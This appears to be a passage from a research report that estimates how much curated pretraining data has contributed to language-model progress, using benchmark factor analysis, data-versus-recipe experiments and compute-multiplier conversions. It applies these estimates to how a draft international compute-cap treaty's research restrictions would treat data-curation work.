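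"Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?" recommends very small learning rates for the small runs used to rank datasets. It compared the rankings from small runs with those from larger models, of up to 1 billion parameters, with settings tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 at rates below 10^-4. But by the paper's own explanation, the ranking at tiny learning rates mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the test text. The method predicts well which dataset will do best on the Pile, but this doesn't establish which one makes a model more capable in general.

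Nezhurina and colleagues found that the ranking of ordinary web datasets stayed mostly the same from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, with wider gaps at the larger sizes. MixtureVitae was the exception, rising from near the bottom to about the level of FineWeb-Edu. Choices about how often to repeat text seem to carry over less reliably between model sizes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeating text derived from Wikipedia 36 times beat 24 times at 35 million parameters but lost at 80 million. For fine-tuning data, *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best selection for a 1.5-billion-parameter model came second of seven at 7 billion, while the third-best fell to fifth.

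The largest DataDecide models used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, around 1,400 times less than a cap of 10^24. An 80% success rate over a fiftyfold increase in compute is useful to a developer choosing what to try next, but it's weak evidence for the ranking at the cap.

### A common factor across many benchmarks

Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. Among the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A researcher can therefore combine dozens of scores into one number for general ability by extracting a common factor. This is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the difference between models.

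Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this to find out which safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. Their method has four steps:

1. Make a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the set of weights (with squares adding up to 1) that makes the models' weighted sums vary most.
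4. Use each model's weighted sum as its capabilities score.

A single component accounted for 78.3% of the variance in scores on 12 benchmarks among 27 pretrained models, and 70.8% among 26 chat models. The capabilities score based on this component was then compared with scores on safety benchmarks. It had a correlation of 78.7% with MT-Bench, which researchers use to measure how well a model's answers match human preferences, so a better MT-Bench score may just mean a more capable model.

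To test a dataset this way, a researcher would take the benchmark weights from ordinary models and use them to calculate capabilities scores for models trained on the old and the new data. A benchmark-fitted dataset can still raise the score, because the score includes the benchmarks it was fitted to. Six of Ren and colleagues' 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA, are among BETR's ten targets. Suppose all 12 weights are 1/√12, or 0.289, and a dataset raises the six targeted scores by 0.3 standard deviations without changing the others. The capabilities score then rises by 6 × 0.3 × 0.289 = 0.52, which is nearly the difference between Falcon 40B Instruct (0.54) and Llama 3 8B Instruct (1.10) in Ren and colleagues' results.

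Benchmark fitting shows up in the residuals, the differences between the actual scores and those the common factor predicts. A broad gain would leave them close to zero. Here, a rise of 0.52 in the capabilities score predicts a gain of 0.15 on every benchmark. The six targeted benchmarks gained 0.30 and the other six did not improve, so the residuals are 0.15 and −0.15.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

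expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. When capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the scores and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

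The calculation doesn't account for how a model got its scores. If curation lifted a model with a capability of 140 from 25% to 48% on ARC-AGI and changed nothing else, that benchmark alone would imply a capability of about 145. The model's other scores would pull the estimate back down, but Epoch includes any model with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so two fitted benchmarks could have a large effect. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a variant that could expose this, which keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but recalculates capability from a single domain, such as software engineering or mathematics. A researcher could likewise calculate capability separately from targeted and untargeted benchmarks, and a broad gain would raise both estimates by similar amounts. The index's benchmarks are mostly too hard for small pretrained models, so testing those models this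 way would require easier ones.

The factor also depends on which models and tests are included. The first component in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) changed when the researchers left out Meta's models, and they declined to infer an underlying safety factor from that component. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that earlier studies found one, two or three factors, and attributes this to changing sets of models and limited sets of benchmarks. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 models and found that leaderboard questions aren't independent of one another, so a thousand questions may provide less evidence than a thousand independent ones would.

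Epoch's correlations also come from models of many ages and sizes. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, which raises the correlations even if better data for one test doesn't help with another.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer announces a new filter and an independent team tests it as follows:

1. Before seeing the filtered data, the team lists its tests. They are the developer's ten target benchmarks, 39 that the developer never used, and a set of programming problems.
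2. It trains models on the old and the new data at several compute budgets, with three random seeds each, and tunes the learning rate separately for each dataset.
3. It calculates a compute multiplier for each group of tests.
4. It removes any overlap with the tests from the new data and retrains the largest model.
5. It gives the largest models the same kind of instruction training and scores them again.

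All the results are invented, and steps 4 and 5 don't change them. The last two columns assume that scores rise ten points per tenfold increase in compute and that the multipliers hold at the cap.

| Tests | Multiplier | Change in score at equal compute | Old-data compute that matches a 10^24 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten targeted | 2.1 | +3.2 points | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| 39 untargeted | 1.3 | +1.1 points | 1.3 × 10^24 |
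| Code | 0.9 | −0.5 points | 9 × 10^23 |

On the targeted tests, the filter is worth more than a doubling of compute. It looks slightly harmful on code, but the half-point drop is small compared with the variation of up to 2 points between runs in DataDecide, so the team couldn't tell a compute multiplier of 0.9 from 1. The average multiplier depends on how the team weights the tests, with a geometric mean of 1.43 if all 49 benchmarks count equally and 1.35 if the three groups do.

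A regulator who uses a compute cap to limit general ability should use the 1.3 figure. The 2.1 figure includes the effect of targeting those ten tests, and the averages change whenever someone adds more tests of one kind. To offset the gain, the regulator would lower the cap to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or to 4.8 × 10^23 using the 2.1 figure. The choice matters more as gains accumulate, since three such filters, if their gains fully stacked, would multiply effective compute by 2.2 on the untargeted tests and by 9.3 on the targeted ones.

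If the regulator is worried about one particular ability, such as breaking into computers, then 1.3 is too low, because a developer could aim the same method at that ability. The 2.1 is a better guide to the multiplier the method would then reach than the 1.3 or the 0.9.

### The dispute over "genuine"

Some researchers would reject the idea that the 1.3 is the genuine gain and the rest an artefact. The BETR paper argues that quality inherently depends on the task, since nobody can rank a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article without a purpose in mind. On that view, a gain on the 39 untargeted tests is no more genuine than a gain on the ten targeted ones, because the 39 are just another list of tasks.

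*Advancement or Acceleration?* uses "genuine" differently, for gains that persist with unlimited data. Such gains come from moving the training text towards a target, so a gain limited to ten benchmarks can be genuine in this sense.

Even if every gain depends on tasks, researchers can still measure its breadth by counting the kinds of task that improve, and its transfer by checking whether tasks that nobody targeted also improve. In one BETR experiment, targeting a collection of mathematics exercises raised the average over the ten benchmarks from 56.0 to 60.4. None of the ten is a mathematics test, although MMLU includes some mathematics questions. Targeting arXiv papers lowered the average to 52.6. Some targets evidently transfer much better than others, and researchers can find out which by experiment. The exercises may have helped partly because their question-and-answer form resembles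 the benchmarks.

How much transfer to expect depends on why benchmark scores rise together. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it helps with everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. As slight evidence for the contingent world, the article cites a second, smaller component of the scores. Anthropic's Claude models score high on this component, which goes with skill at operating computers and weakness in vision and very hard mathematics.

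A more direct test is to hold compute fixed and change only the data. If the gain is broad, data that raises MMLU should raise other scores too. But using BETR to target MMLU lowered the score on LAMBADA, and MixtureVitae led on two tests but trailed on the other nine. Both gains look fitted to particular benchmarks, though the models were small.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the stronger claim that an index built from benchmarks measures a tendency to get high benchmark scores and is a distorted reflection of ability. Ho is less sceptical. He agrees that developers can tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real use, but he would discount estimates of fast progress only slightly, because models do generalise to some extent, though he wishes he could be more precise.

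## How much of pretraining progress came from better data

Most estimates of pretraining progress give a single rate at which the compute needed to reach a given score falls, without separating the gains from better text from the gains from better ways of training on it. Separating them requires training old designs on new text and new designs on old text. Patel and Han published such an experiment in September 2026.

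### Old and new recipes on old and new text

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one open model recipe and one public text collection. A recipe is everything about a model and its training except the text, such as the architecture, optimizer and learning rate schedule. The 2019 recipe came from GPT-2 and the 2025 recipe from OLMo 2. The 2019 text collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the 2025 collection was Ultra-FineWeb.

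They trained models at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, with at least three random seeds for each point on the curves. To find the best model size for each budget, they compared the models' loss on held-out text from their training collection, which is a fair comparison because the text stays the same. They then scored the models on OLMES, an average over ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

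At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data had a compute multiplier of 12.0 and the newer recipe one of 3.7. Over six years, these equal annual multipliers of 1.51 for data and 1.24 for recipes. Multipliers compound, so it makes more sense to compare their logarithms, which attributes about two-thirds of the combined gain to data. Patel and Han instead divide 12.0 by 3.7 and report that data gave 3.24 times the gains of recipes.

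They also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and collection at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted a simple sum to the scores:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the data

This explains 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% is noise and interactions, so Patel and Han conclude that better recipes and better data mostly work independently of each other.

The compute figures suggest more overlap than that. Moving from the 2019 versions of both to the 2025 versions was worth a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, while multiplying the two separate factors, 12.0 and 3.7, gives 44. Gains in score can add up even when the compute multipliers don't multiply. Suppose a better recipe always adds two points, and scores rise four points per tenfold increase in compute on the old data and eight on the new. The recipe is then worth a factor of 10^0.5, or 3.2, in compute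 on the old data but only 10^0.25, or 1.8, on the new.

If the joint gain is 15, the contribution of data depends on the order of counting. It is a factor of 12 if data is counted first and about 4 (15/3.7) if data is counted after the recipe. On a log scale, data therefore accounts for between roughly half and nine-tenths of the gain, which is at least as much as the recipe in either order.

### Why the 12.0 may not hold elsewhere

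The ten benchmarks are questions in English prose, and models score higher on them when trained on data that suits such questions. The Pile scored much worse than OpenWebText, although it is newer and far more varied. Patel and Han suspect that its research papers, code and court opinions help little on such tests, and they expect coding or problem-solving tests to give very different multipliers. Ultra-FineWeb's classifier also learned from examples chosen by measured gains on similar benchmarks, so part of the 12.0 multiplier probably comes from fitting the benchmarks. In the BETR experiments, choosing data with knowledge of the tests added a factor of about 1.5.

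The measurements are noisy. The GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, although it did better at smaller budgets and reached a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu. The multipliers for GPT-NeoX and the Pile are extrapolated, and the grid of 49 models had only one seed per cell. Patel and Han tuned little besides the learning rate, and they expect the true uncertainty in the recipe multipliers to exceed their error bars.

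Patel and Han's largest budget, 10^19 FLOP, is 100,000 times smaller than a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Data may matter less in a run near the cap. Larger models may tolerate noisier text. Leading developers also train on up to 100 times the near-optimal number of tokens per parameter, so a strict filter would leave them repeating the same text dozens of times. Some recipe changes do nothing for a small run but stop a large one from failing or running out of memory. Patel and Han think this is the main value of work on recipes, and a compute multiplier at 10^19 FLOP can't measure it. They didn't test whether data matters less relative to recipes at larger scales.

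Improvements may also run out. Most of the collections are subsets of the same Common Crawl archives, and a developer can improve a fixed body of text only so much by selecting from it. Patel and Han left out synthetic text, newly collected sources and material written by paid experts, so their estimate of 1.51 a year covers almost only the curation of web pages. It therefore matches what a ban on curation research would cover more closely than the broader estimates do.

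### Estimates from published models

The broader estimates come from models that developers have already released. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on WikiText, taken from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. They assumed that progress acts like a growing supply of parameters and data:

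N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y_0))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y_0))

Y is the year, Y_0 is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress. Replacing N and D with N_eff and D_eff in the usual formula for loss gives a curve that can be fitted to the models. Compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a and b add. If the parameters needed for a given loss halve every 24 months and the tokens needed halve every 12, the compute needed halves every 8. The fitted halving time for compute was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3, or roughly a factor of 3 a year.

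In that fit, data efficiency contributed more than parameter efficiency. Better use of data accounts for 16.8% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and better use of parameters accounts for 2.1%. The rest comes from more parameters and more data. The 16.8% may not all come from better text, because Ho and colleagues say that their model can't distinguish better text from algorithms that learn more from the same text. In Epoch AI's later review, Anson Ho calls the result weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it.

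Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the often-quoted gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and report no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. In its summary of the work, Epoch AI warns against applying the result to models trained on small budgets. The estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

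*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty, reaches a far higher rate because it measures catch-up progress. This is the fall in the compute needed for a score after some model has first reached it. For each score level on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis fits a line through the models that set a new low in training compute to get a yearly rate. The median over the levels was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. Overall, MIRI expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

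The rates for single score levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 a year. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, took that spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. He first attributed it to two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, but withdrew that claim when a rerun without them still gave a median of 16 and an average of 44. His other objections still stand: later developers fit their models more closely to benchmarks, leaked questions build up over time, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. He still agreed that 3 a year is too low for catch-up.

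Catch-up also includes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. A distilled model needs little training compute because someone else has already done the computation to train the larger one. The MIRI figure is therefore weak evidence about the effect of filtering or weighting web pages.

Epoch AI's review estimates software progress across all of training at a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho, who wrote it, says his guess might change from day to day.

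| Estimate | Measured on | Multiplier per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, data only | Ten easy benchmarks, 2019–2025 | 1.51 | 1.45–1.57 |
| Patel and Han, recipes only | Same | 1.24 | 1.19–1.29 |
| Patel and Han, both together | Same | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on fixed texts, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 1.5–64 |
| MIRI | Index of ten benchmarks, 2023–2025, later training included | 20 | 2–200 |
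| Epoch AI | Judgement from published estimates, all training | 10 | 2–50 |

Ho and colleagues recalculated their 95% interval on updated data. Patel and Han's intervals are so narrow partly because they reflect only the noise in their own runs.

Dividing 1.51 by one of the larger rates would not give the share of progress that came from data, because the rows differ in period, tests and kinds of training. Patel and Han found slower progress than Ho and colleagues, which they attribute partly to the small scale of their runs and the omission of tokenizer improvements.

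### Gains that grow with compute

In his review, Ho finds a tenfold gain per year hard to reconcile with the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which aren't very different. The models came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold gain between them. He thinks the likely explanations are that much of the gain came from better data and that some of the better designs became more valuable as developers used more compute.

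Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the claimed 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small transformer and reverted its newer components, such as the optimiser, the normalisation of numbers between layers and the way the model encodes word order. Most of these components gave less than a 2-fold gain. Together with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older recurrent network, they gave a 7.9-fold gain at about 10^15 FLOP, less than the 21.7 that comes from multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han's joint gain fell short of the product in the same way. Multiplying 7.9 by other papers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token (2), better datasets (3) and better tokenizers (1.6) brings the total to 75.8. This leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

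They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted the loss L to the training compute C:

L − 1.9 = A/C^α

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could remove, and α measures how fast the rest shrinks. α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute by about 2.4. A developer who switched to transformers in 2017 and then only bought more chips would seem to make steady progress on this measure.

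At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the 2023 budget, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gives a factor of 352. A 2022 correction to how developers split compute between parameters and tokens gives 3.7, and everything that doesn't depend on scale gives 2.6. The combined factor is about 3,360, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gives an earlier total of 6,930.

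Both totals are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, which stopped at about 10^18 FLOP for transformers and below 10^17 for LSTMs. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter can put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The division into a few large changes and many small ones is more reliable, because it held in every version of the sensitivity test.

This supports Ho's point that a compute cap would hold back some gains. Gundlach and colleagues add that developers might not discover improvements that appear only in large runs. They didn't test whether this is true of gains from better data. Patel and Han found a factor of 12.0 from data at 10^19 FLOP, so at least some of the gain from data doesn't need a large run.

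### Why a study of loss says little about data

The total of 3,360 falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues list data selection as one possible cause of the gap, along with tokenizers, errors in the exponents and many small innovations. Their experiments did not measure how much better data contributed, because they trained every model on C4 and measured its loss on C4.

Changing the data in such an experiment wouldn't have helped much, because loss on a fixed text can get worse while test accuracy improves, as happened with D4. The 22,000 has the same limitation, since it comes from loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text. Better data may have raised benchmark scores a lot while hardly changing that number. Neither the 22,000 nor the 12.0 bounds the other, because they measure different things.

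The earlier total left a gap of only about 3. In an online discussion, one reader observed that, on a naive reading, data could have contributed no more than that in 11 years, but doubted the inference because both estimates used loss. A coauthor of the paper replied that the team doesn't claim data fills the gap, let alone that it explains broader improvements in capability. The framework uses loss, and researchers don't understand well how loss relates to performance on tasks. The coauthor's personal view was that many specific changes had produced many specific differences in ability, which are hard to count in the same units.

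Steven Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, makes a similar point in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) and tests it against nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open model that matches GPT-2 on the CORE benchmarks. Training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to more efficient use of chips and 8 to better data, since nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu and GPT-2 on pages linked from Reddit. These factors are guesses that he chose so that they multiply to 600. The ones for data and algorithms aren't far from Patel and Han's 12.0 and 3.7, but they are too rough to count as independent confirmation.

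### Millidge's case for data

Before Patel and Han's experiment, Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Forecasters count compute and put everything else under "algorithms". Yet Qwen3, a family of Chinese open models, performs far better than Meta's much older Llama 2 with nearly the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes nearly all of the improvement to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks people test models on. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each take in around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he can tell, from large AI developers.

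He presents this as an impression from experience, without detailed evidence. He suggested testing it by training 2022 and 2025 designs on both 2022 and 2025 data at fixed compute, and he expected the datasets to account for most of the gain. Patel and Han's grid is close to that test, and its results broadly matched his expectation at very small scale.

For curation, the most important objection is that Millidge's "data" covers far more than choosing among existing pages. It includes questions and answers by paid experts, synthetic mathematics and code, and practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Qwen3's advantage could come almost entirely from these, so Millidge could be right about data even if filters and mixture weights matter little.

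Ho finds the argument for better data strongest on synthetic data and distillation. Epoch AI's review cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the ability of its larger teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. But the 3% figure omits the compute used to train BERT, and some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress. Ho isn't convinced that data alone explains the measured progress. But he thinks better data explains the past year's gains more easily than designs whose benefits depend on scale, because capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

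Some critics doubt that progress from data can be separated from progress from algorithms. One reader of Byrnes's essay argued that better synthetic text comes from better algorithms, and that practice tasks are useless without a method for learning from them. Curation has the same problem, since DataRater's filter is a learning algorithm used only to choose better text.

Another reader pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, reaches a given HellaSwag score with about a tenth of the compute used by Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, two open model families from 2023. The reader offered this as evidence of a large gain without synthetic data. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much book text as the other two, which used the Pile, so the data could explain the difference. DeepMind may also have had better settings. Without an experiment that swaps the training text, nobody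 can tell how much the data mattered.

Millidge accepts that developers have chosen training data to do well on the tests. He says Llama 2 would probably do better than Qwen3 on questions about obscure old forum posts, and he thinks nobody should care, though the difference might matter to a regulator trying to limit general ability.

### Could AI systems do the data research?

According to Patel and Han, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that many past improvements in pretraining data look like work that automated researchers could do. Testing a filter on small models takes little compute. Judging by the smallest DCLM scale, a run of 10^19 FLOP takes about half a day on one H100, and a single run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP uses as much compute as 100,000 of these small runs. Patel and Han therefore think that data progress could speed up a lot once AI systems automate AI research,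 even though it has averaged only 1.51 a year.

The 2026 evidence is modest. The agents in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* did well mainly by adjusting existing rules. This supports Greenblatt's point about running many tests, but it gives less reason to expect agents to invent a new kind of method, such as a classifier trained on measured improvement.

Automating the search for better filters makes it faster, but the search still relies on small experiments, which can rank filters wrongly or favor one that did well by luck or by overfitting the tests. If the stock of web text is nearly fixed, automation might only mean reaching the limits of curation sooner.

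Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the wider worry that AI systems improving AI would run short of data. It concludes that shortages would slow the early stages but wouldn't stop progress from accelerating. Forethought warns that AI systems may be worse at using techniques they invent than those they inherited, because little will have been written about the new ones. This is much less of a problem for web page curation, since researchers have already published its methods, code and test results in detail.

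## How a restriction on research would classify data work

Under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, better data could keep making the strongest legal model more capable. If Patel and Han's rate of improvement, a factor of 1.51 a year, held for five years, developers could use 10^24 FLOP to match a model that would have taken 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. An agreement can prevent this only if its research rules cover data work, and most drafts of such rules leave unclear whether they do.

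### What Article VIII of the draft agreement restricts

In Article VIII, Scher and colleagues restrict only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. ASI is artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their list of restricted research covers decentralised training, the manufacture of AI chips, the design of better chips, and improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI systems. Data work could fall only under the last category. An improvement to training methods counts if it would "significantly increase" a model's capabilities towards superintelligent performance or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed to develop such systems. This applies whatever the size of the experiment, so Article VIII could forbid a study even if its model used less than 10^22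 FLOP and needed no approval to train.

Neither Article VIII nor its notes mention data curation. The notes mention training data once, where Scher and colleagues remark that modern AI systems need far more data than people do and infer that much better algorithms remain to be found. Elsewhere they treat data as a source of progress, explaining the low training thresholds partly by improvements in "algorithms and data", which make models trained with a given amount of compute more capable over time. Their Article II definition of "methods used to create frontier models" includes data curation and data generation alongside architectures and optimisers, but Article VIII doesn't use that term.

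The MIRI team's agreement is a revision of an earlier draft treaty, which is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Article VIII* of the draft restricts any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would raise capabilities or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient. *Article II* has the same list, which includes data curation. The restriction applies to improvements of any size and has no exemption for particular applications. It would have covered Lee and colleagues' research, which found that deduplication saves 7% of training tokens.

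A lawyer could read the change of wording in two ways. The drafters may have dropped the defined term to narrow the rule, which would leave data work unrestricted, or they may have meant "methods for training general-purpose AI systems" as a plainer name for the same list. The second, broader reading seems stronger, because Scher and colleagues restrict research to stop progress at fixed compute, and they count data among the causes of that progress.

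Even on the broad reading, a data project has to meet one of the two tests, and neither has a numerical threshold. A method can also pass one test and fail the other. On the lightly cleaned web pool, BETR reached DCLM-Baseline's scores with 45% less compute, which an official might call dramatic, but at equal compute its lead was only 1.7 points, which few people would call significant. The phrase "such systems" is also ambiguous. If it means general-purpose systems, an official can estimate the saving from curves of score against compute, but if it means superintelligent ones, nobody can, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need.

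Setting a high threshold for "dramatically" would defeat the purpose of the article. If only a tenfold saving counted, a developer could combine ten improvements of 1.3 times each, worth a factor of 13.8 if they fully stacked, without doing restricted research. In the notes to Article VIII, however, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI systems more efficient to train. By that standard, even the 7% from deduplication would count.

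Restricted research is either Controlled or Banned. Governments must monitor Controlled research and open it to review by the Research Controls division of the agreement's technical body. They must prevent Banned research, and nobody may fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. A team building a quality classifier can carry on while a reviewer looks at its results if the project is Controlled, but if it is Banned, the team has to stop and its members can't publish the recipe or lecture about it.

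Scher and colleagues give no criterion for sorting research into the two classes and leave that to the division, where each member country has a representative. The head of the technical body can also move the boundary of restricted research immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council (initially the United States and China) approves it. In an online discussion of the draft, one reader described the arrangement as a committee that decides what counts as research towards general AI and bans it, and worried that the committee would face strong pressure to loosen the rules. A member of the drafting team replied that the team didn't have good answers yet on the details of Article VIII.

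The article exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or industrial automation, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. Selecting manufacturing text for a specialised model, as in *ManufactuBERT*, would probably qualify. A filter for general web text usually wouldn't, since developers use it to train general-purpose models. Mathematics is harder to classify. One filter tested in *Advancement or Acceleration?* greatly raised scores on school word problems but barely changed those on the science and mathematics parts of MMLU, so officials would have to decide whether skill at word problems is an application or a general cognitive capability.

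### Whether other proposals mention data

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement, from May, repeats the two tests and doesn't mention data research. A month later, Scher (2026) was more explicit in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, arguing that a lasting halt has to address compute, algorithms and data because progress in one can offset limits on the others. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with a research ban, including reviewing training data for "prohibited data improvements" and keeping algorithms and data from spreading. Scher, who helped write the draft agreement, therefore expects that a ban could cover some data work, but the paper deliberately leaves open which research to prohibit.

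*The Closing Window* (August 2026) argues that governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. It says these limits would ideally be aimed narrowly at research that raises general capabilities, but it does not address their exact scope.

An older proposal, the 2023 draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines an algorithmic improvement as an advance in AI algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that reduces the compute, data or time needed, among other things. A filter that lets a developer reach the same score with fewer tokens would fit this definition if filtering counts as an AI technique, which is unclear from the wording.

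The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, supports some preparatory action on automated AI research, partly because it fears that a political backlash against AI could lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans. A ban on all research on data curation might be such a measure, since it would also cover spam removal.

### Converting a compute multiplier into months of progress

To judge whether a gain is "dramatic", it helps to compare it with ordinary progress. If the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of g each year, a method with a compute multiplier of M is worth t years of that progress, where g^t = M. Solving for t gives:

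t = ln M / ln g

Scher and colleagues use a yearly factor of 3. At that rate, a multiplier of 2.1 corresponds to ln 2.1 / ln 3 = 0.742/1.099 = 0.68 years, or about 8 months. The table repeats the calculation for several gains at three yearly rates: Patel and Han's 1.57 for data and recipes together, the draft's 3 and Epoch AI's 10. The invented filter comes from the worked example on telling broad gains from fitted ones.

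| Gain | Multiplier | Months at g = 1.57 | Months at g = 3 | Months at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented filter, untargeted tests | 1.3 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| BETR over DCLM-Baseline | 1.8 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| Invented filter, targeted tests | 2.1 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| BETR over unfiltered text | 4.7 | 41 | 17 | 8 |
| Transformer, as cited in the draft | 7.2 | 53 | 22 | 10 |
| All data progress, 2019–2025 | 12.0 | 66 | 27 | 13 |

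The assumed annual rate of progress, g, matters at least as much as the choice of filter. A multiplier of 2.1 equals 20 months of progress at one rate, 4 months at another, and about 2 months at the factor of 60 a year that MIRI has suggested for catch-up progress.

The rate should come from the same kind of measurement as the multiplier, but it usually doesn't. The factor of 12.0 took six years to accumulate, but at g = 3 it counts as only 27 months. Ho and colleagues measured the factor of 3 by loss on fixed texts, which better data may hardly change, while Patel and Han measured the 12.0 by benchmark scores. Patel and Han's own joint rate of 1.57 converts the 12.0 to 66 of the 72 months that passed, which is at least consistent. That figure counts data before recipes, and the other order would give data a much smaller share.

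Scher and colleagues use the transformer as their example of a sudden advance that would endanger the agreement. The relevant figure for BETR is 1.8 (6 months), compared with 7.2 (22 months) for the transformer. The table also gives BETR a figure of 4.7 over unfiltered text, which is fairly close to the transformer's, but developers had stopped training on unfiltered text long before BETR. BETR's figures are also based on benchmark scores, while the transformer's is based on loss.

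The gains from the transformer and BETR probably also change differently with scale. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolated factor of 352 for the transformer in a large run is equivalent to more than five years of progress at g = 3, so 7.2 may understate the gain from switching to it. BETR's gain has no such upward trend and may shrink. No single data filter measured so far appears to match the transformer's gain, so concern about curation has to rest on many modest gains in a row.

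### Three ways to write the rule

Drafters could define restricted data work by its method, by its measured effect or by its purpose.

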